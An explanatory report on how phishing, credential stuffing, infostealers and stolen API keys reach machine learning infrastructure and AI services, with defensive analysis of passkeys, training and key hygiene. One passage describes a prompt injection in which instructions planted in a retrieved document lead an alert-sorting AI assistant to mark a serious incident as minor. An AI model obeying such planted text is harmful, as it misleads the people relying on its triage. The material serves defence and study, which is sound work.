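# Phishing, credential stuffing and man-in-the-middle attacks on machine learning infrastructure

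## What parts of a machine learning system can ordinary hacking reach?

Machine learning infrastructure consists of the computers, software and accounts that people use to build and run models. It includes data stores, notebooks, training clusters, model registries and inference servers. A model is a set of files containing mostly weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model's outputs become useful. These files are stored on ordinary computers and protected by ordinary logins. Someone with the right login can copy, change or delete the weights with very little knowledge of machine learning.

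Intruders can get that far using several methods that criminals used against banks and email providers before large language models existed. Phishing means deceiving a person into giving up a credential, approving access or running malicious software. Credential stuffing means trying username and password pairs stolen from one service on other services, automatically and in bulk. In a man-in-the-middle attack, someone secretly reads or changes traffic between two parties who believe they are connected directly.

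### One model, from raw data to a public service

Suppose a company trains a chatbot to answer its customers' questions. JFrog's *From MLOps to MLOops* outlines the basic steps. Developers choose an algorithm, feed it data, optionally place the trained model in a registry, and then either build it into an application or put it on a server that answers requests. Companies have built a good deal of automation around these steps, called MLOps (machine learning operations).

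The path begins at a data store, which is a collection of files or a database, usually on rented cloud servers. In this example, it holds years of customer emails and support chats, which the company has paid people to clean and label. Data engineers write to the store. Data scientists read from it, as do the programs that clean new data every night and feed it to training runs. A thief might want the data to sell, to build a rival product or to read the customers' correspondence.

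A data scientist then opens a notebook, a web page for writing code, running it a few lines at a time and seeing the results underneath. Hawkins's *Becoming the trainer*, which draws on work for IBM's X-Force Red, a team that breaks into clients' systems with their permission, reports that notebooks can contain credentials for other services, sometimes in plain text. This can happen when a scientist pastes in a password so that the code can connect to a database. That password may be more useful to an intruder than the rest of the code.

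Working code moves to a code repository, which keeps every version of the company's programs. Hawkins notes that training environments commonly fetch updated code and run it automatically. A developer's permission to edit the repository can therefore amount to permission to run programs on the training machines. The private code is also valuable in itself. *Towards Secure MLOps* (2025), a survey of attacks on these pipelines, recounts how one misconfiguration at the face-recognition company Clearview AI exposed credentials that gave access to its code repositories.

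Training happens on a cluster, a group of machines with specialised chips. Engineers start jobs there, administrators maintain the machines, and a scheduling program assigns the work. The most obvious target is computing time, which is expensive and which a thief can use for something else. According to the same survey, attackers used ShadowRay, a weakness in the login controls of software that spreads work across many machines, to seize computing resources and take data in September 2023. Clusters also hold copies of the training code and data, as well as environment variables, which are settings that the operating system passes to a program when it starts. Hawkins found credentials for other parts of the infrastructure among these variables.

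Each training run leaves weights and descriptive files in artifact storage. The best results go on to the model registry, which tracks versions and marks the one that customers should get. A thief who reaches the registry can therefore tell which of many experimental files is worth stealing. Machine learning engineers publish models to the registry, and a deployment program reads from it, typically without anyone checking the model it retrieves.

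The last part of the system is the inference server, which loads the chosen model's weights into memory and answers the public. It may keep logs of customers' prompts and the replies, and if the chatbot can look up an order, the server also needs a key to the order database. Operations staff and monitoring programs have internal access to the server, while customers use its public interface. Even customer access is worth stealing. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* describes sellers offering AI services at 70 to 90 percent below the standard subscription price, some of them through hijacked accounts.

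### How a computer decides who is asking

*Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025) sorts the assets of a machine learning system into five layers, from data down to network equipment. It puts passwords, tokens and cryptographic keys in the data layer, beside the datasets and the models. This makes sense because a credential, meaning anything that proves identity to a computer, is usually a short piece of data. An attacker can copy it as easily as any other data, and the owner, who still has the original, may not notice.

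After a person logs in with a password, the service gives the browser a session token, a long random string that the browser sends with every later request so that the person doesn't have to type the password again. The session lasts until the token expires or someone cancels it. An API key does a similar job for a program that calls another program through an application programming interface (API). The program sends the key with each request, and the key often stays valid for months. Anyone who presents a valid token or key generally gets in. Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in* found that thieves look for session tokens and API keys in particular because they can often reuse them without going through a login.

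Many of the accounts along the chatbot's path are service accounts, which are accounts used by programs rather than people. The nightly cleaning job and the deployment program each run under one. Service accounts need broad and constant access to do their work, and they have no individual user who might question a strange login notice.

Multi-factor authentication stops an intruder who has only the password by requiring a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone or the touch of a small hardware key. But the check happens at login, so it does not stop an intruder who steals the session token issued afterwards. Service accounts and API keys normally work without such a check, because the programs that use them have no person present to complete it. TLS, the protocol that encrypts connections and lets a client check the server's identity, protects credentials from eavesdroppers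 as they travel across the internet.

Access depends on both an account's identity and its permissions, which determine whether it can read a file, change it, or grant access to others. An attacker needs only read access to the model registry to steal a model, but needs write access to tamper with one.

*Towards Secure MLOps* summarises work by IBM's testers on three commercial platforms, Azure Machine Learning, BigML and Google's Vertex AI. An attacker with valid credentials could poison training data, steal both data and models, and reach connected company-wide data stores. Hawkins and Thompson, in *Abusing MLOps platforms to compromise ML models and enterprise data lakes*, blame companies' rush to adopt AI, which has often led them to overlook security. Such tests show what an intruder could do, but not how often it happens. Recorded Future's *2025 Cloud Threat Hunting and Defense Landscape*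 (2026) gives some evidence on this, though for cloud computing in general. Valid accounts and misused credentials played a part in every case where its analysts saw attackers get past the edge of a cloud environment.

### Fooling the model or breaking into its computers

Academic research on AI security has mostly concerned adversarial machine learning, which studies ways to exploit what a model has learned, rather than ordinary hacking. Foundjem and colleagues define several types of attack. An evasion attack uses an input that has been carefully altered so that it looks normal but the model misclassifies it. A poisoning attack plants false examples in the training data. In an extraction attack, the attacker queries a model many times and trains a substitute on the answers. In an inference attack, the attacker uses queries to find out what was in the training data. Of the 93 threats that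 Foundjem and colleagues collected, 55 came from the scientific literature and 38 from incident records.

An attacker can make a machine learning system fail without breaking into it. Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf (2026), in *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems*, give the example of an AI assistant that sorts security alerts for a company. An attacker plants instructions in a document that the assistant later retrieves, and the assistant follows them and marks a serious incident as minor. Nobody has stolen a password or entered a server, and a conventional security test would find nothing wrong. Allahbakhsh and colleagues want testers to count this as a successful attack. They also grant that in many systems the most important route will still be to compromise ordinary resources such as credentials, registries and service accounts.

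An intruder who controls the computers running a model also controls the model, and can therefore pursue the aims of adversarial machine learning without using any of its techniques.

| Aim | By exploiting learned behaviour | By breaking into the infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| Make the model give wrong answers | Craft misleading inputs, or slip false examples into data the company will collect | Replace the model in the registry, or edit the data store |
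| Obtain the model | Send many queries and train an imitation | Copy the weights |
| Learn what was in the training data | Send queries and infer it from the answers | Read the data store |

*Silent Sabotage*, by Oliveira and Fiser for the security company Trend Micro, examines how an attacker could replace a model stored in a container registry. These registries store packages that each hold a program and everything it needs to run, which increasingly includes an AI model. In a scan that seems to date from 2024, Oliveira and Fiser found 8,817 supposedly private registries open to the internet with no login, 6,259 of which appeared to accept uploads from anyone. The 3,579 registries they analysed closely contained 1,453 distinct models, some belonging to companies that sell traffic cameras and face recognition to cities.

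Then, in a mock-up of their own, they simulated what an intruder could do by taking a package out of the registry, altering the model inside and putting the package back. Any system that fetched the package afterwards would run the altered model. Because the company's own deployment process delivers the tampered model, the attacker does not have to find an input that fools the camera or get false examples past whoever curates the training data. Oliveira and Fiser add that standard accuracy tests could miss the change if the model misbehaves only on particular inputs.

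Oliveira and Fiser inferred from the servers' responses that they had permission to upload, but did not upload anything. An independent researcher whom they cite did upload harmless packages, and succeeded at 3,719 of 4,569 open registries, so the inference was probably sound. These registries were all unlocked, so the count is little evidence of how easily an intruder could get into a locked one. However, a stolen credential with write access puts its holder in the same position as a visitor to an open registry.

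A company that signs its models cryptographically and checks the signature before loading one will catch a swapped file. ONNX, the most common model format in the scan, had no such check built in. Signatures don't protect against the planted document in the alert-sorting example, because that attack alters no files.

### The stages of an intrusion

Intruders rarely gain access to anything valuable straight away. Suppose someone phishes a data scientist at the chatbot company. The stolen login gives access to one notebook and little else. The intruder looks for other machines, accounts and data within reach, and finds that the scientist left a key to a more privileged account in the notebook. The intruder uses the key to move laterally, which means using access to one machine or account to reach another, and gets into the registry. The theft or tampering happens only at this point. In real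 intrusions, the search and lateral movement can repeat several times, because the intruder can see more of the network from each new account.

Defenders have a standard vocabulary for these stages, taken from ATT&CK, a public catalogue that the American non-profit MITRE maintains. MITRE (2026) says the catalogue's tactics and techniques are based on real-world observations of attackers. A tactic is what the intruder is trying to achieve at a given moment, such as getting in or finding passwords, and a technique is one way of achieving it. The part that covers company networks has 15 tactics and 227 techniques, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for October.

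ATLAS, begun in 2020, is ATT&CK's sister catalogue for attacks on AI systems. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that it has moved to monthly releases and that one industry project helped to develop or update more than 45 techniques. The July 2026 edition of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) lists 16 tactics and cross-references 14 of them to matching tactics in ATT&CK. Entry appears as Initial Access, exploration as Discovery, theft as Collection and Exfiltration, and tampering mostly as Persistence or Impact. The other two tactics are specific to AI, one for gaining access to a model and one for preparing an attack on it. MITRE added Lateral Movement only in October 2025. Its entry lists places an intruder may move to, including model registries, notebooks, training pipelines and AI agents, which commonly have wider permissions than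 an ordinary user.

MITRE ATLAS has separate entries for phishing and stolen logins. It lists Phishing under both Initial Access and Lateral Movement, because an intruder who is already inside can phish other employees. Valid Accounts, which covers the misuse of existing credentials, including API keys and passwords, is listed under Initial Access and Privilege Escalation. MITRE warns that a compromised credential may give an attacker write access to the models and data that a company uses in development or production. Both entries have the highest maturity rating, "Realized", which means that attackers have used these techniques in real incidents.

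The grade doesn't show how common a technique is, and poisoning of training data also has this grade. Grades can also be out of date. ATLAS grades phishing that uses deepfakes (AI-generated voices or video of real people) as only "Feasible", although the references in the same entry include a reported $25 million fraud against the engineering firm Arup.

One ATLAS case study, *Microsoft Azure Service Disruption*, combines a conventional break-in with an adversarial attack. A team of Microsoft's own testers gathered information about a target model, entered the network with a valid account, and found the model file and its training data, which they copied out by conventional means. They then used their private copy to work out inputs that would fool the original. If they had only been able to query the live service, its operators could have seen each failed attempt.

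## How does phishing get into an organisation that builds or runs AI?

The testers in the Azure case study entered the network with a valid account. An outsider has to get one first, often by phishing. Someone who phishes a data scientist at the chatbot company may get the scientist's password, a logged-in session, permission for an outside application or device to use the account, or malware running on the scientist's workstation. A defence against one of these may not stop another.

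An attacker can steal a password with just a copy of a login page that stores whatever people type into it. Multi-factor authentication usually defeats this, so attackers began relaying the whole login to the real site instead.

### How a relayed login gets past a one-time code

In July 2025, attackers used a relay against the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public store from which programmers install libraries for Python, the main language of machine learning. They emailed people who had published libraries there, asking them to verify their email addresses. PyPI (2025) warned at the time that the sender's address had a j in place of the i in PyPI's real address. PyPI's email settings help mail servers spot messages that forge its address, but they cannot catch messages sent from a different one.

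The link led to a server at the same misspelt address. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2025), this server fetched pages from the real PyPI and showed them to the visitor, so only one wrong letter in the address bar distinguished the site from the real one.

When a user tries to log in through such a relay, it sends the username and password straight to the real site, which asks for a one-time code. The relay shows that request to the user, who reads the code off a phone and types it in. The relay submits the code before it expires. The real site cannot distinguish the relay from the user's browser, so it sends the relay a session token, which gives the attacker a live session.

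The one-time code fails because it is a short number that contains no information about the website where it is typed. It proves only that somebody has just looked at the right phone.

TLS doesn't help either. The browser checks that the server holds a certificate for the address in the bar, and the attackers had obtained one for their misspelt address. The user has an encrypted connection to the wrong server. (Reading traffic between two machines when nobody has gone to a wrong address is a different problem, which a later section covers.)

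PyPI found four accounts that the attackers had phished. The attackers used one to publish two malicious versions of num2words, a library that turns numbers into words. The project's owner deleted the first version, but the attackers had also created an API token, and the second version appeared. The owner then found the unfamiliar token and removed it. Both versions were gone within hours. Hawkins observes that training environments often fetch and run new code automatically. This suggests that even a few hours could matter to a machine learning team, including one that never received a phishing email.

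The attackers seem to have collected the email addresses from the public descriptions of their victims' libraries. *New string of phishing attacks targets Python developers* describes a similar wave that September, this time with emails threatening to suspend the accounts of people who did not respond.

Criminals can also rent relays as a service. Microsoft (2026) reported that phishing linked to one such service, Tycoon2FA, fell 92 percent from its earlier average after an operation against it in March, and that no other service had replaced it at a similar scale by the end of June. Other campaigns continued. Microsoft (2026) traced one that ran for two days in April and used a relayed login to steal session tokens. Its emails looked like internal notices and told employees that their company had opened a review of their conduct. *35,000 Users Targeted in Phishing Campaign in Just Two Days*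 (Alger, 2026) reported that the campaign targeted more than 35,000 people in over 13,000 organisations.

### Why a passkey does not work on a fake site

A passkey replaces the one-time code with a digital signature. When someone sets one up, their phone, computer or hardware key creates two linked numbers: a private key, which stays secret, and a public key, which it sends to the website. The device stores the private key under the website's address.

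At each later login, the website sends a new random number. The browser requests a passkey stored for the address it is actually connected to. After the user unlocks or touches the device, the device signs the number together with information about the address. The website uses the public key to check that the signature is genuine and that the signed data contains the number it just sent and the right site.

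On the misspelt PyPI site, the browser would have found no passkey to use, because it compares addresses exactly. The user doesn't have to notice the wrong letter. Even if the relay had passed along the real site's random number, a signature made for the wrong address would have failed the real site's check. PyPI says the attackers could not have used the second factor of anyone who had enrolled a device of this kind, and it recommends such devices to all its users.

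In research Google published in 2019, codes sent by text message stopped 96 percent of bulk phishing attacks and 76 percent of targeted ones. No user who relied only on hardware security keys, which work the same way as passkeys, fell for targeted phishing during the study. Relay services have become much easier to rent since then, so codes probably stop a smaller share of attacks today.

A passkey protects an account much less if the account still accepts weaker login methods. An attacker can use a fake page to collect the password and a code instead, and the user may assume that the passkey isn't working. Companies therefore need to switch off those methods, including for people who say they have lost their device.

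Attackers have also used the move to passkeys as a pretext. Microsoft (2026) described a September campaign whose lures were about setting up a passkey. In one case, an intruder signed in from a device the company did not manage, and the login showed signs of being relayed. After completing multi-factor authentication, the intruder opened the page that lists an employee's applications, then several management tools, and searched the company's online storage for sensitive files, all in the same session. Many companies let staff reach everything through one login. At the chatbot company, the list of applications might include the notebooks and the model registry.

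### Approved access and malware

Sometimes the attacker asks the user for permission instead of interfering with the login. Many services let users grant an outside application access to their email or files. The user logs in on the genuine site, with a passkey if they have one, and approves the request. The application then receives its own token. A related feature lets people sign in on a device with no keyboard, such as a television, by typing a short code into a genuine web page. If the code came from an attacker's device, entering it signs that device in to the user's account.

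Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, documented a phishing variant that used app-specific passwords. Google lets people create these passwords for older programs that cannot handle multi-factor authentication, and each one opens an account without a second proof of identity. The attackers persuaded Keir Giles, a British expert on Russian influence operations, to create such passwords and hand them over.

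Passkeys don't protect against this attack, because the user is on the right website and means to approve the request. Administrators can help by limiting which applications employees can approve and turning off sign-in methods that nobody needs. Intruders can also get in through a legitimate application that was already approved if they break into the company that makes it, as happened in the breach of the web-hosting company Vercel.

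Malware on a workstation gets around login protections too. It can copy session tokens from the browser and keys saved in notebooks and settings files. People who work with AI often try new tools, so a fake tool is a plausible lure. In May 2025 Google's security company Mandiant described a group that advertised fake AI video generators on social media. The downloads contained software for stealing passwords and session tokens.

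In October 2024, OpenAI reported that a group it suspected was based in China had emailed its staff while posing as a ChatGPT user with a problem. The emails had an attachment containing malware that would have given the attackers control of the recipient's computer. OpenAI's existing security controls kept the emails out of employees' work inboxes. The attempt is evidence that AI developers are targets, and that ordinary filtering can stop a phishing email before an employee has to decide whether to trust it.

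| What the attacker obtains | How | Does a one-time code keep the attacker out? | Does a passkey? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A password | A copied login page | Usually | Yes |
| A live session | A relayed login | No | Yes, if the account accepts nothing weaker |
| An approved application or device | The user grants access on the genuine site | No | No |
| Control of a workstation | A malicious attachment or download | No | No |

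### The TA419 campaign

Some phishing groups pick their targets carefully. *Hallucinating Credibility* (2026), by the email security company Proofpoint, describes several campaigns from July 2026 in which a China-aligned group that Proofpoint calls TA419 targeted American experts on AI policy. As Otto (2026) reports in *AI policy circles targeted in China-linked phishing operation*, the group impersonated Lynne Parker, a former senior official in the White House science office, and the economist Heidi Crebo-Rediker. It invited people to join an AI policy committee or contribute to a report on export controls. In February the group had posed as a senior employee of Anthropic and asked an analyst for comments on the military's use of Claude, the company's AI model.

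The first emails contained no malicious link, so a filter looking for one would have found nothing. Only people who replied received a link, which led to an imitation of Microsoft's file-sharing service. According to *Chinese spies impersonate White House, Anthropic figures to phish AI policy experts* (Markovic, 2026), clicking on a document there opened a fake login prompt, drawn inside the web page to look like a separate browser window. Whatever the victim typed went on to Microsoft's real servers, and the attackers' software was designed to capture the session token that came back.

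This trick defeats the standard advice to check the address bar before typing a password, because an attacker can draw an address bar that shows any address. When a browser looks for a passkey, it uses the address of the page it has actually loaded, not the one in the drawing.

Proofpoint counted fewer than ten targets in a handful of organisations. AsiaOne's *Chinese hackers impersonated ex-US official to steal emails from AI experts* (2026) quotes Proofpoint's conclusion that the targeting suggested "an intelligence interest in US policymaking rather than technology theft alone". The word "alone" leaves open an interest in technology as well. Stan's *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says* (2026) omits the word, which makes the finding sound firmer than it was.

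Proofpoint based its attribution on the group's malware, servers and choice of targets. It did not directly link the campaign to the Chinese government, which has long denied cyberespionage, or say whether any account had been compromised. The group wanted access to the mailboxes of people who influence AI policy, and nothing published suggests it was trying to reach training clusters or model weights. But the method would work just as well on an engineer who receives an invitation to review a paper.

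Bulk phishing campaigns also impersonate AI companies. Microsoft (2026) observed a campaign in April in which attackers posing as Anthropic emailed more than 2,000 organisations over three days, accusing recipients of breaking Claude's usage rules. The campaign collected credentials and access tokens, and targeted the information technology industry most. A developer who depends on Claude has good reason to worry about losing access, and may respond in a hurry.

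### Emails written by AI

Attackers may choose fewer than ten targets because writing a believable approach to each one takes work. Language models can do much of that work cheaply. *Devising and Detecting Phishing (2023)* tested emails on 112 participants. GPT-4's emails got 30 to 44 percent of recipients to click, while emails that people designed using a set of rules about deception got 69 to 79 percent. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns (2024)* found no such gap. Emails from human experts and emails that an AI system researched and wrote on its own both had click rates of 54 percent, compared with 12 percent for generic scam emails.

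The later experiment had 101 participants divided among four kinds of email. If the groups were about equal, each had around 25 people, so a rate of 54 percent could easily be off by 20 points in either direction. The results support the comparison with generic scams fairly well, but the groups were too small to establish an exact tie with human experts.

Two studies looked at why tailored emails are convincing. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), participants rated emails that AI had written from people's public social media posts as more realistic and less suspicious than real phishing emails. The better an email fitted its recipient, the less suspicion it raised. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) varied the amount of detail more systematically. They asked 180 working adults in the United States to judge emails that GPT-4o had written about the participants'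 own jobs. The least personal emails mentioned only the workplace. The next level added the person's name and job title, the third their responsibilities, and the fourth a colleague and a shared project.

Each additional level raised the average rating by 2.4 points on a 100-point scale and the odds that a participant would choose to open the link by 28 percent. Going from the lowest level to the highest, a difference of three levels, raised the rating by about 7 points and roughly doubled the odds. Wrong or vague details made people more suspicious, so an attacker with poor information may do better to include fewer details. Participants knew that all the emails were fake and only stated what they would do, so the study is better at comparing emails than at predicting behaviour in a real inbox. GPT-4o is also now an old model.

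The phishing emails criminals send may be much less polished than those researchers can produce. Proofpoint's *2026: The Year of AI Slop* (2026), published in December, contrasts the warnings about AI-assisted phishing with a "much sloppier" reality. Proofpoint sells protection against phishing, so it would have little to gain from playing down the threat. Its observation is compatible with the experiments, because a criminal who sends millions of emails can profit from careless ones, while the few groups that target a particular person have reason to take more care.

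### Does training stop people clicking?

Companies commonly train their staff to resist phishing, and many do so by sending simulated phishing emails and showing a lesson to anyone who clicks. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian et al., 2025) reports the best evidence on this practice, from a trial at a large hospital system.

In the trial, 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health each received one simulated phishing email a month for eight months in 2023, drawn from a set of ten. The hospital assigned the employees at random to five groups. Four groups saw different kinds of lesson after clicking, some static pages and others interactive exercises, and the fifth saw only an error message. The researchers adjusted for differences between the emails in their analysis.

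Training reduced the failure rate by an average of 1.7 percentage points, which was statistically significant, but the choice of email had a much larger effect. Fewer than 2 percent of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, while almost 31 percent clicked on one about a change to holiday policy. If a company's simulated emails get easier to spot each month, its click rate will fall even if nobody has learned anything, so the comparison with an untrained group was very important. Over the eight months, 56 percent of employees clicked at least once.

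If a team of 20 people has access to the chatbot's model registry, and each person independently has a 10 percent chance of clicking on a given phishing email, the chance that at least one of them clicks is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent. Cutting each person's chance by 1.7 percentage points lowers that to about 82 percent, which makes little difference to an attacker who needs only one account.

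The lessons may have failed partly because few people read them. More than half of the training sessions lasted under ten seconds, and employees completed only 24 percent of them. Those who finished an interactive lesson had 19 percent lower odds of failing later than those who started one and left. People who finish lessons may be more careful to begin with, though Ho and colleagues note that finishing a static lesson had no such benefit. They also found no connection between clicking and how recently someone had completed the hospital's compulsory annual course.

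Earlier research looks more favourable to training mainly because much of it took place in laboratories, where volunteers spent several minutes on the material. Randomised trials in workplaces have mostly found little benefit. Ho and colleagues cite a 15-month study of 14,000 employees by Lain and colleagues, in which people who received training did worse than those who did not. A smaller follow-up by the same team found a modest benefit, but a plain email warning of consequences for failing again worked equally well. Much of what training achieves may come from reminding people, and reminders cost little to send.

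The remaining case for training rests more on getting people to report phishing than on stopping them from clicking. Ho and colleagues measured whether people clicked on an email, not whether they reported it. One report can protect everyone else who received the same email, so a company can benefit even if most of its staff notice nothing. In the 15-month study, Lain and colleagues also gave employees a button for reporting suspicious emails. They found that the reports exposed new campaigns quickly, employees kept using the button over long periods, and the security team could handle the extra work.

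Reports from users mattered in the real cases too. Alex Engler, a former White House official, received one of the TA419 emails, thought it seemed slightly off, and discovered by asking others in his field that the sender was an impostor. At PyPI, the first report was an email from a user on a Saturday afternoon. An on-call administrator picked it up about six hours later, PyPI published a warning on Monday morning, and the company that had registered the fake address suspended it two hours after that. The site stayed up for almost two days after the first report. PyPI depends partly on volunteers, so a company with a security team on duty at weekends should be able to act faster. It can delete the email from other inboxes, block the address and cancel the sessions of anyone who logged in.

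Reporting is less reliable against the most carefully prepared emails. Among participants in the study by Francia and colleagues who did not choose to click, those shown emails that were more personal were less likely to report them and more likely to delete them. Deleting a suspicious email protects the employee who received it but does not warn colleagues who may receive a similar one.

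## How are reused passwords and stolen keys used against AI services?

An attacker can sometimes log in without phishing anyone. Suppose the data scientist at the chatbot company uses the same password for work and for a shopping site. If thieves steal the shopping site's password database, they also have a working login to the company. They can discover this by credential stuffing, which means trying stolen usernames and passwords on other services. Lists of stolen logins may contain billions of these pairs.

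People sometimes use "credential stuffing" to mean any login with a stolen password, but other methods need different defences. In password guessing, an attacker tries many passwords on one account. In password spraying, the attacker tries a few very common passwords on thousands of accounts. Infostealers are malicious programs that copy saved passwords, session tokens and keys from an infected computer. Other attackers look for keys that developers have published by accident, such as in public code or in a settings file left in an uploaded dataset.

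| Method | What the attacker starts with | Does a unique, random password stop it? | Does multi-factor authentication stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password guessing | One username | Yes | Usually |
| Password spraying | Many usernames and a few common passwords | Yes | Usually |
| Credential stuffing | Pairs stolen from another service | Yes | Usually |
| Infostealer | Malware on someone's computer | No | Not if the malware copies a session token |
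| Exposed key | A key in public code or data | No | No |

### How often does a stolen password work elsewhere?

For *A Two-Decade Retrospective Analysis of a University's Vulnerability to Attacks*, Nisenoff, Golla and colleagues (2023) had an unusually good record for measuring password reuse at the University of Chicago. The university doesn't let people return to an old password, so since late 2002 it had kept a hash of every password they used. A hash is a scrambled version of a password that a computer can check a guess against but cannot easily reverse. The researchers searched more than 450 breaches of individual websites, and 12 large compilations of breaches, for people who seemed to match one of the university's 227,976 usernames. They also generated variations on each leaked password, because many people change a character or two when they reuse one. The university's security staff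 then compared these guesses with the stored hashes.

The researchers found the current password for 3,618 accounts, about 1.6 percent of the total. Among the 14,328 accounts whose university email address appeared in a breach, they found a current or former university password for 32.0 percent. Common passwords were a smaller problem. Of the 3,751 the researchers tried, only 696 were current.

A real attacker would find this harder in some ways, because the researchers had a complete list of usernames and could make hundreds of guesses for one account without setting off an alarm. Of their correct guesses, 54.7 percent were exact copies of leaked passwords. If the same share holds for current passwords, exact reuse exposed roughly 0.9 percent of accounts. But well-connected criminals probably have stolen databases that the researchers never saw.

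Security companies usually report successes as a share of attempts, and their figures vary widely. Shape Security typically saw 0.1 to 2 percent of stolen credentials work on another site, according to *How successful are attacks that take advantage of password reuse* (2017). myNetWatchman's *The Real Economics of Credential Stuffing* gives a range of 0.00018 to 0.025 percent. A million stolen pairs would open 1,000 to 20,000 accounts on the first estimate and about 2 to 250 on the second. One likely reason for the gap is that many people on a stolen list have no account at the site under attack. An attacker who has narrowed the list to one company's employees avoids most of these failures, so the university's figures are a better guide to the risk for a single organisation.

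### The arithmetic for a laboratory

Suppose an AI laboratory has 500 staff, and each has a 1 percent chance of using a work password that is both reused and exposed. An attacker trying exposed passwords would have about a 99 percent chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰) of finding at least one that works, and would find five on average. Even if each person's chance were 0.1 percent, the attacker would have a 39 percent chance of finding at least one.

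Suppose the laboratory requires multi-factor authentication on all but 10 accounts. A password alone opens only those 10, so the attacker's chance of getting into at least one account falls to 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10 percent, even with the same passwords.

The second figure is probably too optimistic. It is calculated as if the 10 exceptions were as safe as everyone else's accounts, but accounts left out of a new security rule are often old, shared or forgotten, and their passwords have had more time to leak. Nisenoff and colleagues found that roughly half of the accounts affected by a breach were still vulnerable five years after it became public. If each of the 10 accounts had a 5 percent chance of an exposed password, the attacker's overall chance would be about 40 percent. Finding the last few accounts without a second factor is therefore worth considerable effort.

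One reused password can also lead to more powerful credentials. In 2016, attackers got into a private code repository that Uber's developers used. They said they had hijacked 12 employees' accounts by credential stuffing. Multi-factor authentication was available, but those accounts didn't have it switched on. The attackers found keys in the code to Uber's data store on Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud platform, and used them to reach the records of 32 million users outside the United States. An intruder at the chatbot company could use a developer's reused password to reach the training data in the same way.

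### What infostealers take

In 2024, criminals stole data from customers of Snowflake, a company that stores and analyses other businesses' data in the cloud. The security firm Mandiant found that the thieves had logged in with usernames and passwords that infostealer malware had copied from infected computers, in some cases as early as 2020. It found no evidence that they had broken into Snowflake's own systems. The accounts lacked multi-factor authentication, and many of the passwords had stayed the same for years. Mandiant and Snowflake notified roughly 165 organisations that they might be affected.

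The thieves used the passwords on the service they belonged to, so this wasn't credential stuffing in the strict sense. Customers with long, random passwords that they used nowhere else would have been just as exposed. A second factor would have stopped the thieves from logging in with a password alone.

Infostealers have collected AI accounts in the same way. The security company Group-IB found more than 101,000 ChatGPT accounts in stolen data that criminals traded between June 2022 and May 2023. The credentials came from users' infected computers, so the number is not evidence of a break-in at OpenAI. Criminals could rent an infostealer cheaply in 2024, for about $200 a month on average.

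Early infostealers mostly took data saved in the browser. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* that some now look for the settings files of AI coding assistants, which can contain API keys in plain text. Google also told The Hacker News about DUSTMAKER, a credential stealer optimised for the automated systems that build and test software (*Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours*, 2026). Those systems may hold the keys to everything they are allowed to update.

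### Why an API key is a weaker point than a staff password

An API key normally works without a second factor. It also tends to stay in use for a long time, because replacing it means updating every program that uses it, and any program still using the old key will stop working.

An API key can also end up in more places than a password, such as a notebook, a settings file, an error log and a container image (one of the packages that container registries store). Code repositories keep old versions, so a key that a developer deletes from the code remains in those versions and in the copies on colleagues' laptops. Deleting it achieves little unless someone also cancels it.

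*Someone will pay $60 a month for your AI key* (Heaton, 2026) describes how researchers at Stony Brook University tested what happens to exposed keys. They put working keys for AWS, OpenAI and Anthropic inside 300 decoy container images and published the images on eight public registries without advertising them. A bot tested one of the AWS keys 7.86 seconds after publication. The balance on the OpenAI keys went unspent for weeks, and then someone used it up in under 24 hours. The researchers suspect that thieves had checked the keys and resold them to buyers, who kept them until they needed them.

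In an experiment with decoy keys, thieves drained only the AI keys with unrestricted permissions. This suggests that narrow permissions make a key less attractive to thieves as well as limiting the damage, although the experiment can't show how a thief would treat a restricted key that gave access to something valuable.

Other reports from November suggest that a fast response is necessary but difficult. According to Heaton, Microsoft described an attacker's AI agent that took only five minutes to search for a secret and then copy data from the service where the victim stored its cloud keys. Amazon set up decoy servers that looked like AI services and watched criminals' agents approach them between 3 October and 5 November. In the largest campaign, the agents stole AI keys and used them to pay for the models that ran the agents. They placed little value on keys that had been public for more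 than 30 days, presumably because they expected the owners to have cancelled them.

### The trade in stolen model access

A stolen AI key is easier to turn into money than a stolen database password. The password thief still has to find a buyer for the data, while many people already want cheap access to good models, and the key's owner pays for whatever they use. The cloud security company Sysdig named this kind of theft LLMjacking in 2024.

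At first, attackers used models the victim had already switched on. Later, they used stolen cloud credentials to switch on models themselves. CyberInsider's *LLMjacking attacks escalate* reported that some attacks in 2024 cost more than $100,000 a day when they used the most expensive models. On 11 July that year, attackers sent over 85,000 requests to Bedrock, Amazon's service for running models from several companies.

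Pillar Security's *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* describes an organised online marketplace that, by early 2026, was reselling access to more than 30 model providers. It took payment in cryptocurrency or through PayPal and advertised on Discord and Telegram. Pillar recorded 35,000 attack sessions, an average of 972 a day. The attackers mostly looked for AI servers left open to the internet, so they didn't always need a stolen key.

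Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (November 2026) draws on cases that Mandiant investigated. Sugue (2026), in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills*, reports that the victims included banks and other financial companies, retailers, and technology and transport companies in North America, South America and Asia Pacific. Some faced fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in one day, and David (2026), in *LLMjacking*, reports that some bills reached $1 million before the victim cut off access.

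One reseller, Jet Night, offers "unlimited" use of leading models for about $60 a month. Google believes it runs on stolen keys. In one incident, an attacker supplying the service made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours. Jet Night has admitted to outages, which Google thinks occur when victims notice the charges and cancel their keys.

According to Heaton, Google found that these cases began with stolen cloud logins and access keys, tokens for code-hosting accounts, AI keys in public code, AI services with no login, or a known flaw in LiteLLM, a program that passes requests to different AI providers. One group of attackers also used phishing. They invited employees to join a group for AI users, sent them to the provider's real site, and asked them to copy and paste back some technical text that contained a live login token.

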